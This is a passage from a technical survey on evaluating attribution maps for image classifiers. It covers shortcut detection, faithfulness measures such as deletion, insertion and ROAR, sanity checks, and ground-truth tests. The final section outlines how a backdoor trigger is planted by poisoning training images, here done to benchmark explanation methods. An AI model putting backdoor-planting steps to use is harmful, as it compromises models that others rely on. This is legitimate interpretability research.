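DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at another hospital can miss shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections. A model could therefore use either as a shortcut and still score well at a new hospital if the same association held there.

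Some shortcuts have no particular location in an image, which makes them harder to see on an attribution map. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each trained to recognise one kind of shortcut. In its tests, image sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative cases in COVIDx, a widely available collection of X-rays, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method tests the data directly, without an attribution map.

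### Agreement with radiologists

Comparing maps with the regions that radiologists consider important might help catch a model that relies on the wrong part of the image. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) used eye-tracking on chest X-rays and found a correlation of 0.63 between one radiologist's gaze and that of the others, compared with 0.19 to 0.44 for versions of Grad-CAM.

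Gaze is a weak standard, though. Agreement among the radiologists themselves fell to 0.03 after correction for the tendency to look at the centre of the image. A low score also doesn't show whether the problem lies in the map or the model, since a faithful map of a model that uses shortcuts should differ from a radiologist's gaze.

A high score does not rule out a shortcut either. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* summarises a study by Bassi and Attux, who trained a network to classify X-rays as COVID-19, pneumonia or normal. The network's relevance maps highlighted areas that radiologists had also marked as potentially important, but the researchers still found signs of bias in the data.

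### Looking for an unknown shortcut

DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to suspect their data, but a developer without that suspicion must notice the problem from the maps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether this is realistic in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they gave the images of one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as having learned the shortcut if adding the signal to images of other classes changed more than 85 per cent of the predictions to the linked class, and as normal if it changed fewer than 10 per cent.

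They then compared gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. These are the ranges of similarity across the four methods, where 1 means identical:

| Task | Models that learned the tag | Normal models |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

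The maps highlighted the tag in models that relied on it, but also in models that didn't. For dog breeds, the plain gradient map resembled the ideal map more closely in the normal models (0.76) than in those that had learned the tag (0.71). Every method had difficulty with blurred backgrounds.

In the accompanying study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw only predictions gave the shortcut model a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. They gave the normal model a 4. The maps made people slightly more doubtful of the shortcut model, but not enough to reject it. The shortcut model's median fell below 3 only among people who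 had been warned and who saw a different kind of explanation, which scores named concepts such as "tag".

To test for a visible shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain it and explaining the class it is linked to. This matters when there are many classes, because people usually explain the predicted class. If a tag in the image is evidence for "pre-puberty" but the classifier predicts "late puberty", a map for the predicted class may not show that evidence. A map contrasting the two classes would include it.

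### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the similarity scores used by Adebayo and colleagues are hard to interpret. They instead tested whether another machine-learning model could detect a learned shortcut from a classifier's map. For each of three shortcuts (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 classifiers with it and 100 without, on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained a detector on maps from 70 classifiers in each group and tested it on maps from the rest.

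With integrated gradients, the detector was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time on one set of flat shapes and at least 98 per cent on a set of three-dimensional shapes. On the three-dimensional set, it was almost perfect even for pictures from unrelated classes that didn't contain the shortcut, where Cardozo and colleagues could see no sign of a problem.

This makes it hard to argue that maps are nearly independent of the model. It is compatible with the watermark study, where training had a small but statistically clear effect on the maps, because a detector that examines the whole map can use differences that a single average misses. However, the detector may be detecting any side effect of training on altered pictures rather than reliance on the shortcut. It also needs many examples of models with the same shortcut, so it can't yet find an unknown shortcut.

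Comparing many maps can also help people find shortcuts. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy, which shrinks the maps for a class to a common size and groups similar ones, so that a person can inspect a few typical patterns. For the horse class, it produced separate groups for maps that highlighted the horse and rider, the hurdles, the copyright tag in upright pictures, and the copyright tag in wide pictures.

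It also found a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square inputs, so they had padded the images by repeating their edge pixels. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain strips of blue sky, which the network had learned to use. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. So maps can help reveal an unknown shortcut, at least when it leaves a recurring visible pattern and someone tests it afterwards.

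*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) adds a statistical test to this kind of search. The test divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution and compares the rankings of three models over a whole dataset. It therefore compares models instead of relying on a judgement about one map, which the watermark and tag experiments suggest is necessary.

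An attribution method that works on one model may fail on another. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) requires a map to outperform the best trivial control at predicting the effect of altering an image, under more than one kind of alteration. No attribution method met this standard on a detector that classified 96 of 100 edited images as real, but most of the same methods met it on another detector.

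## What faithfulness means and how tests on altered inputs measure it

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. Researchers can't measure this directly in a deep network, so they usually alter the input and check whether the output changes as the attribution implies. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for such a check in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. "Agreement" means the attribution predicts the change in the output to within a stated tolerance. "Validity" means training prepared the model for inputs altered in this way.

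### Faithful, plausible and accurate

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) discuss a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. People who know dogs would find a map of the dog's face more plausible than a map of the snow, but only the snow map would be faithful to this network. Real maps can also look right for the wrong reason. In Gupta and Arora's experiment, gradient times input produced a map showing the outline of a bird even when the network's weights were random.

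Faithfulness is also separate from the model's accuracy. If the husky network labels a wolf in snow "husky", the prediction is wrong, but a map that highlights the snow is faithful and shows the developer what to fix. A better network might recognise every husky by its face, and its map could still be unfaithful, for instance by highlighting the snow because it is bright.

### The main measures

Let s(x) be the output under test, such as the predicted class's logit or probability, and let φ_i be the attribution of feature i. S_k is the set of the k highest-ranked features out of d, and R is a set that someone has picked out as important, usually the top few. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, collect most of the common measures:

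| Measure | Formula | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | (1/d) Σ_k s(x without S_k) | low |
| Insertion | (1/d) Σ_k s(only S_k) | high |
| Comprehensiveness | s(x) − s(x without R) | high |
| Sufficiency | s(x) − s(only R) | low |
| Infidelity | average of (Σ_i φ_i I_i − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² over random changes I | low |
| Faithfulness correlation | correlation of Σ_{i in S} φ_i with s(x) − s(x without S), over random sets S of one size | high |

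Deletion and insertion plot the model's output as features are removed or restored, and the score is the area under the curve. The score uses only the order of the attributions, so attributions of 3 and 1 score the same as 300 and 1. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on the chosen features, and sufficiency tests whether those features alone are enough to produce it. The last two measures, one of which is infidelity, also use the sizes of the attributions. For the lynx logit, attributions of 3 and 1 have an infidelity of zero because they predict the effect of every change exactly.

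Papers define "deletion" differently. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026), it removes the least important features first. With the same replacement values, that score equals one minus the insertion score, so it adds no information. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5 per cent of a text's tokens at a time and records how often the predicted label flips, so a high deletion score is good in that paper.

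Møller and colleagues also train a second network to produce rankings that maximise the insertion score directly. This makes sense if the goal is a high score, but a single ranking can't always give the highest possible score at every step. Suppose feature a alone gives a score of 0.6, b or c alone gives 0.1, a with either b or c gives 0.7, and b and c together give 1. A ranking that starts with a, the best single feature, can't also have the best pair, b and c, as its first two features.

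### A deletion test on the lynx

Two features can be removed in only two orders. The table shows the lynx logit and probability for the full photograph, after the first removal, and after the second. The area is the average of the last two values.

| Removed first | Logit | Area | Probability | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 4, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.867, 0.665, 0.333 | 0.50 |
| Tufts | 4, 3, 0 | 1.5 | 0.867, 0.488, 0.333 | 0.41 |

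A lower area is better in the deletion test, so fur should come first if the test measures the logit, and tufts should come first if it measures the probability. The insertion test, where a higher area is better, favors the same orders. For the logit, the area is 3.5 when fur is added first and 2.5 when tufts are added first. For the probability, the areas are 0.68 and 0.77.

The attributions 3 and 1 are exactly right for the logit but fail the test on the probability. This doesn't make them unfaithful, because they explain the logit, not the probability. A deletion test compares two methods fairly only if both explain the quantity that the test measures. Otherwise the test partly measures the choice of target. Eriksson and colleagues made the same complaint about the weighted contrast.

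A method can also have an advantage because it works the same way as the test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* gives the example of Value Zeroing, which sets features to zero and records the effect on the prediction. Its advantage on deletion and insertion tests that measure probability is one reason to look at label flips instead. The paper's claim that it should in theory be unbeatable on those tests is too strong, because features interact. For min(x_1 + x_2, 1) at (1, 1), zeroing either feature alone has no effect, so single-feature effects don't show which pair to remove from a longer list of features.

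### What a test on logits measures

Srinivas and Fleuret object to deletion tests on logits altogether. In their reading of the logits as an implicit density model, the change in a logit when an image x becomes x + v is

z_i(x + v) − z_i(x) = log [p(x + v | y = i) / p(x | y = i)]

The test therefore measures how much less typical of the class the altered image is, according to that density. Removing fur lowers the lynx logit by 3, so the altered image is about 20 times less typical of lynxes. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the test measures the sensitivity of the density model, not that of the classifier. They recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

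In the version of the classifier that adds 10 · snow to every logit, removing snow cuts the lynx logit from 14 to 4 but leaves the lynx probability at 0.867. A ranking must therefore put snow first to do well on the logit test, even though removing snow doesn't change the probability. The equation only rewrites the logit in other terms, so the test is still a fair check on an attribution meant to explain the logit.

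Accuracy also avoids the problem, but it is a coarse measure for a single image. Removing fur from our photograph lowers the lynx probability by 0.2 without changing the predicted label, so accuracy stays the same.

### Altered inputs are unlike the training data

Deleting the fur first leaves an animal with tufts and no fur. Our classifier returns a probability of 0.665 for it, but a deep network has not been trained on anything similar, and its output could fall simply because the picture is strange. Hooker and colleagues raised this objection in 2019, as Cai, Ardoin and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026). A drop in the score after deletion mixes the effect of losing important features with the effect of moving away from the training data.

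One response is to fill the deleted region with realistic content, but Picard and colleagues show how this fails for the husky. When the test deletes the snow, an image generator uses the rest of the image to fill the region with more snow, so the feature the network relies on never disappears.

Another response is to train the model on inputs with missing features. Madsen and colleagues built a language model, Steerling-8B, that learned by reconstructing text with randomly hidden tokens. Hidden tokens are therefore ordinary inputs for the model, which meets the validity condition by design. This doesn't help someone who has to explain a model that others trained differently. Even for Steerling-8B, hiding the ten most important words of a passage may produce a text unlike the training texts, in which the hidden tokens were random.

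### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' own solution was to let the model adapt. Their procedure, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, works as follows:

1. Compute attributions for every image in the training, validation and test data.
2. Replace a fixed share of each image's pixels, starting with the highest-ranked.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy on altered test images.

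A large fall in accuracy should mean that the attributions identified the important pixels. But for many popular methods, removing the pixels ranked most important lowered accuracy no more than removing pixels at random.

ROAR can penalise faithful attributions because the new network can learn from features that the old one ignored. Suppose a classifier recognises lynxes only by their ear tufts, although their short tails would work just as well. Faithful attributions give high scores to the tufts, so ROAR removes them, and the new network learns to use the tails. Accuracy stays high, so the attributions get a bad score even though they described the original model correctly. ROAR therefore tests whether a method finds every useful feature in the data, which an explanation of a single model cannot guarantee.

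Cai and colleagues focus on a second problem, the signs of the attributions. ROAR removes the features with the highest attributions first, so features with large negative attributions remain, and these often carry a lot of information about the class. The softmax makes this worse because a feature can raise a class's logit and still lower its probability, as fur does for the lynx when the cougar weight on fur is 5. Fur then gets a negative attribution for the lynx probability, so ROAR leaves it in the picture and the new network can use it.

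In an example with integrated gradients, Cai and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the features, but pixels on the object remained because their attributions were negative. When they removed pixels by the absolute value of their attributions, accuracy after retraining fell to 6 per cent below the result for random removal.

The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class. If a method finds every pixel of a bird and the test paints them grey, the grey area still has the shape of a bird. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reports that the researchers who developed a test called ROAD demonstrated this kind of leak and replaced retraining with a method for filling in the missing pixels.

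### Keeping features instead of removing them

Cai and colleagues reverse the procedure by keeping the highest-ranked pixels, removing the rest, and retraining, so higher accuracy now indicates a better attribution. The attribution now has to find only enough of the features that the model uses, rather than every useful feature.

They also developed a faster version that stays closer to the original model. It freezes every layer except the last, which it retrains on 10 per cent of the training images for a tenth of the usual number of training rounds. This makes it about 100 times as fast as full retraining. Because the frozen layers can't learn to use new features, a short tail that the original network ignored is less likely to keep the accuracy high.

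Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random under ROAR on three small image collections with 90 per cent of the features removed. Integrated gradients ranked first of the three methods on one collection and last on another. It ranked first on all three collections under every version of the test that keeps the top features instead of removing them.

The final score combines the cheap keep test with a matching removal test that ignores signs. It is the area between the two accuracy curves, so it is high when the kept features are useful and the discarded ones are not:

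| Network and data | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| EfficientNet, STL-10 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

The criticism of ROAR is convincing, but the case for the replacement test is partly circular. Cai and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect integrated gradients to do best, and they treat that result as a sign that the new test works. The test also favours integrated gradients because it removes features by setting them to the same baseline that method uses. It also isn't clear that keeping the top pixels stops their outline from revealing the class.

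The transformer result is more reassuring because it was unexpected. Integrated gradients did hardly better than random on that network. Cai and colleagues suggest that most of the path from the baseline may be flat, or that features cancel along it. For example, with the function (x_1 − x_2)², integrated gradients assigns zero to both features along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), although resetting either one to 0 would raise the output from 0 to 1. Adding noise to the points on the path raised the score to about 30 on both ImageNet networks.

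### The replacement value changes the ranking

Deletion tests without retraining also need something to replace the deleted pixels. Picard and colleagues tried 11 replacements, including black, the average colour, random noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled image frequencies. They scored more than 15 attribution methods for a ResNet-50 network on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures. The ranking of the methods under deletion depended heavily on the replacement, so someone could choose a replacement that made a favoured method look best.

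Even for a linear model, which feature a test ranks as more important can depend on how the test alters the features. Suppose the weights are 3 and 1 and the feature values are 1 and 5, so that the features contribute 3 and 5 to the score. If the test replaces each feature in turn with zero, the score falls more for the second, which agrees with gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion. If it instead lowers each feature by the same amount, the score falls three times as much for the first, which agrees with the plain gradient.

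Picard and colleagues prove a similar result for added noise, but with a sign error. Their noise lies between 0 and 1, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the score on average. Following the gradient's order would then give the highest deletion curve instead of the lowest. The general point still holds, because the best order still depends only on the weights.

Insertion gave much more stable rankings for ResNet-50, across 14,000 explanations, but this is only partly reassuring. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each partly restored image was by its distance, inside the network, from the nearest training image. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while 80 per cent of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. Insertion starts from an image made only of replacement values, so it may mostly favour methods that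 quickly make the picture look normal again. Its rankings were also less stable on an image transformer. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but this did not remove the dependence.

None of the 11 replacements both removed information and kept the images close to the training data. With most of them, the network made confident predictions even when the replacement filled the whole image. Picard and colleagues therefore searched for an image that sets the inputs to the network's last layer to zero, and used its pixels as replacements. This balanced the two goals better, but each network needs its own image.

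They plot the logit in their deletion and insertion curves and use the size of the logits to judge how much information a replacement removes. Adding the same function to every logit can change both measures. The study is worth repeating with probabilities, although the linear example suggests that the rankings would still depend on the replacement.

### Why the criteria disagree

Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement isn't measurement error. They constructed a model with four on-off features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three sets of attributions then get these results:

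| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | first, second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | second, third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | third, fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation highest. The first row perfectly predicts the effect of removing each of the four features individually, but its top two features alone give a score of only 1, so they are far from sufficient. Removing the last two features together lowers the score more than removing any other pair, though each matters little alone.

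Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight measures as three choices about which altered inputs to compare, what counts as a good result for each, and how to combine the results. They conclude that "faithful" leaves these choices open because an attribution can be read as different claims. One reader may take it as a forecast of what happens when a feature changes, and another as a list of the features that were enough for the prediction. The constructed example shows that such reversals are possible, but not how common they are. Shanklin and colleagues do cite earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues, which found that measures for saliency maps don't capture a single notion of fidelity.

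Their example is the notice American lenders must send rejected applicants to explain the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If heavy use of credit was an error in the records, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

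Ranking factors by the effect of correcting them one at a time does not always work. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one has no effect, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues therefore want evaluators to justify their choice of measure by the explanation's purpose.

This seems right, but for softmax classifiers their form leaves out another choice, which is whether the score s is a logit or a probability. In the lynx example, two deletion tests that make the same comparisons and combine them in the same way still disagree about fur and tufts, only because they use different scores.

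### Comparing SHAP with steering

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method for SAE Features*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) altered a language model's internal features instead of its text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise. The study used an SAE with 32,768 features from the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small.

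The researchers trained two small classifiers, or probes, one linear and one a neural network, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They computed each feature's attribution for the probe's output and averaged it over 2,000 sentences. Then they steered GPT-2 by increasing one feature at the last token, and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". This difference contrasts two classes, so shifts common to all logits cancel.

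The table gives the rank correlations between attributions and steering effects across 116 features. "Importance" compares only the sizes, while "direction" also accounts for the signs.

| Probe | Attribution | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input (identical) | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
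| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The correlations of 0.26 to 0.28 were weak, though statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. None of the attribution methods had a significant correlation for direction. On the neural probe, the three methods agreed much more with each other (0.42 to 0.80) than with the effects of steering. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no evidence that they are faithful.

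The study is weaker evidence against SHAP itself, because the attributions explain the probe, while steering measures the effect on GPT-2. A probe may rely on a feature that GPT-2 represents but hardly uses. For the linear probe, the attributions are exact by construction, so errors in explaining the probe can't have caused the low correlations.

Averaging probably explains much of the result for direction. In the linear probe, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average in a background sample. The average of that difference over 2,000 similar sentences is close to zero, so its sign is largely random. The raw weights don't have this problem, and their correlation for direction was 0.41.

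Xie and Al-Moubayed compared attributions for individual sentences, which avoid the averaging, with the effect of setting each feature to zero. Among features active in the sentence, the correlation for direction was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one, against −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged attributions. Averaging therefore made the signs worse, but even the attributions for single sentences predicted GPT-2's behavior poorly.

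## Tests in which the right answer is known

Xie and Al-Moubayed could be sure that the attributions for their linear probe were exact. Nobody has a correct attribution map for an ordinary deep network, so some researchers construct cases where they know part of the correct answer in advance. They scramble the network, cut some of its connections, or control the training data so that only one part of the picture predicts the class.

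| Design | What the construction guarantees | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights or labels | The two networks compute different things | Whether either map is right |
| Grid of pictures | Each picture belongs to a different class | Whether the network also uses evidence from the other pictures |
| Separate classification heads | The other pictures can't affect the score | Which parts of the right picture matter |
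| Planted feature | The network can't be accurate without a known region | Whether the rest of the picture matters too |
| Planted trigger | Removing the trigger undoes the prediction | Whether the method finds weaker, natural features |

### Scrambling the weights or the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares each new map with the original. The second shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them. This network has learned nothing general about the classes, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

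Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. In the weights test, guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM maps, which multiply a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also hardly changed. Adebayo and colleagues compare these maps to the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a model.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. After several blocks of an ImageNet network were randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution was similar, but the rank correlation of the signed attributions fell to zero almost at once. Multiplying by the input explains this. Suppose two pixels have values of 9 and 1 and gradients of 2 and 1, so their attributions are 18 and 1. If random weights change the gradients to −1 and 2, the attributions become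 −9 and 2. The brighter pixel still has the larger absolute attribution, but its sign has flipped. Gupta and Arora got both gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation to pass the test by making classes compete for pixels, though mainly because the map for a random network is then almost blank.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of pictures can make a good method fail a sanity check. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit on a black background, a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may highlight it too. The two maps then look alike even if the method depends on the network. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which pictures the test uses.

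They therefore built tasks in which the correct map should look different. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from the espresso's group of classes. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs when the network was random, but only the espresso when it was trained. The published evidence consists of example maps, but it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned.

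*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* also argues that methods can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights. Its criticism that the original tests used unsigned attributions is only partly right, since Adebayo and colleagues also reported signed correlations.

The two findings about guided backpropagation are compatible, because a map can depend on the network and still hardly depend on the class. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, explained each picture twice, once for the correct class and once for another class chosen at random. The two guided backpropagation maps had an average similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical. That makes the method unsuitable for explaining why a classifier chose one class over another, regardless of its results on the espresso task.

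The randomisation checks are best treated as a minimum requirement, because a method that used the weights to generate random noise would pass both.

### A grid of pictures

The four-picture test that Walter and colleagues used is called the grid pointing game. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the picture of the class being explained, so an even spread gives 0.25. The game tests class specificity because every picture contains an object, so a map that highlights objects in general does no better than chance. A good score requires the highlighting to move when the explained class changes.

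A low score doesn't prove that the map is wrong, though. Suppose the grid contains our lynx, a cougar without tufts, a keyboard and a cup, and the network averages each logit over the four cells. The lynx's fur contributes three parts to the lynx logit, its tufts one part, and the cougar's fur another three. An exact attribution for the lynx logit therefore scores only 4/7, or 0.57. If the target is instead the lynx's lead over the cougar, the fur contributions cancel and an exact attribution scores 1.

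*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) introduces a stricter variant called DiFull. The network processes the four pictures separately, and each picture has its own classification head. The other three pictures can't affect that head's logit, so any attribution to them is an error. The bottom-right picture shows the same class as the top-left one, which reveals methods that highlight everything typical of the class. In a milder variant, DiPart, features near a border can still draw on the neighbouring picture.

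Rao and colleagues also compared all the methods at the same layers. Grad-CAM normally explains only the last part of a network, which is easier than tracing a score back to the pixels. For each setting they produced 2,000 maps per method on two ImageNet networks, VGG19 and ResNet-152:

| Method | Grid pointing game | DiFull |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | Poor at the input, better at later layers | Near-perfect |
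| Integrated gradients, input × gradient | Poor at the input, similar to Grad-CAM at the last layer | Near-perfect |
| LRP, with a rule favouring positive contributions | Good at every layer | Near-perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Good at the last layer, poor at early ones | At the last layer, worse than in the grid game |
| Occlusion | Better at later layers | Good, slightly worse at later layers |
| RISE, which averages scores over random masks | Poor | Poor |

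Gradient methods score nearly perfectly on DiFull because a disconnected pixel has a gradient of zero and so gets no attribution. This holds even if the attributions inside the correct picture are mostly noise.

Grad-CAM fails because it averages gradients over the whole feature map. Suppose a feature map for tufts has values of 2, 0, 0 and 2 in its four cells, and the logit depends only on the first cell, with a gradient of 1. The average gradient is 0.25, so Grad-CAM's map is 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. Half of the credit goes to the fourth cell, which can't affect the score. Gradient times input gives 2, 0, 0 and 0.

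This failure probably does not matter for an ordinary ResNet. Such a network averages its last feature maps over all positions before computing the logits, so the gradient is the same in every cell and Grad-CAM loses no information by averaging it. DiFull creates the problem by cutting some of the connections from positions to logits. The problem could also occur in networks that treat positions differently after the last feature map.

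The good results for LRP also call for caution. The score counts only positive attribution, which suits a rule that favours positive contributions, and the results depended heavily on how strongly the rule favoured those contributions.

Rao and colleagues found that blurring an integrated gradients map greatly improved its grid score. On VGG19, the blurred map at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer. But the best blur used a window 257 pixels wide on pictures only 224 pixels wide. A map that coarse can show which picture supports the class, but not which part of that picture.

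### A region the network has to use

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) controlled the training data instead. They started with photographs of two similar bird species and gave each photograph a random label, so the birds no longer predicted the label. Then they altered every photograph with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring or brightening part of it. A network that ignored the alteration would be right half the time. Of 100 networks, 70 were right more than 95 per cent of the time, so those 70 must have used the alteration.

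Random labels are essential here. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, a 2020 paper also led by Adebayo, put dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the class and treated the background as the only correct answer. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those pictures could also classify them accurately from the animals alone, so nobody could be sure whether it used the animals or the backgrounds.

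They scored each map by the share of absolute attribution in the altered region F:

Attr%(F) = Σ_{i in F} |a_i| / Σ_i |a_i|

For a picture without a watermark, F is where the watermark would have been, because its absence identifies the negative class. This avoids the problem in the ball experiment, where networks seemed to recognise dogs by the missing ball.

Zhou and colleagues expected a share of the attribution close to 100 per cent. SHAP came closest, with an average of 69 per cent for regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. An even spread would score 40 per cent. Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME did worse. The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. SHAP also detected large watermarks more easily than small ones, although developers most need help with small ones.

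The expected share of 1 is too strict for some alterations, because the network has to use the altered region but may also use the surroundings as suppressors. Suppose a region's brightness is b in an ordinary picture and b + 1 in a brightened one, and the surroundings have brightness b in both. Subtracting the surroundings' brightness from the region's then detects the alteration perfectly. If b is 2, a brightened picture gives attributions of 3 for the region and −2 for the surroundings, so the region's share of the total absolute attribution is only 60 per cent, even though the classifier and the attributions are both correct. This applies less to a watermark, which a network can often recognise by its shape.

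A high share doesn't prove that a method is faithful either. Clark and colleagues found that maps highlighted watermarks even in networks that didn't benefit from them. A fair test therefore needs a matching set of networks for which the planted feature is useless.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues restored a correlation between the birds and the labels, with each photograph keeping its original label with probability r. For a perfect network, Shapley values for accuracy give the alteration a share of at least 1.5 − r, or at least 70 per cent when r = 0.8. The researchers expected the alteration's share of attribution in the maps to fall clearly as r rose, but it did so only for SHAP on watermarks. The comparison is loose because these Shapley values divide up accuracy over a whole dataset, while the maps explain single predictions.

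They also tested attention weights, which some language networks use to combine words and which people sometimes read as attributions. In beer reviews with random labels, they changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network was right over 97 per cent of the time, but articles received only 8.6 per cent of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words. This may be partly because the network mixes each word with its neighbours before applying attention, so attention to a neighbouring word can still carry information about the article.

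### Planted triggers

A backdoor attack trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the picture. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used such attacks to test attribution methods:

1. Add a faint watermark to some training pictures, change their labels to the target class, and train the network on the mixture.
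2. Explain the target class on a picture with the trigger.
3. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with the same pixels from the clean picture.
4. Record how often the network still predicts the target class and how much of the trigger the map found.

This is a deletion test with an unusually good replacement value. The clean pixels remove the trigger without leaving a grey patch, and the altered picture is always a mix of the clean and triggered pictures, both of which the network can handle.

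Yang and colleagues explained both logits and probabilities on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), a set of road signs (43 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). Grad-CAM and a related method did better with probabilities, while integrated gradients and its variants did better with logits. For plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the better target varied, although logits helped them locate the trigger.

That is the reverse of Lerma and Lucas's advice to use logits for Grad-CAM and probabilities for path methods. It also differs from Kim and colleagues' finding that integrated gradients did worse with logits, although their test favoured explanations of the probability. Yang and colleagues' results are less likely to have that bias, because the same choices did better whether they measured the change in logits or in probabilities.

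Logits may be preferred here because nothing in the picture except the trigger supports the target class. Explaining the probability instead cancels evidence that classes share, such as the lynx's fur, but here there is little to cancel, and the drawbacks of saturation remain. The balance could be different in an ordinary picture of a lynx, where shared evidence matters more.

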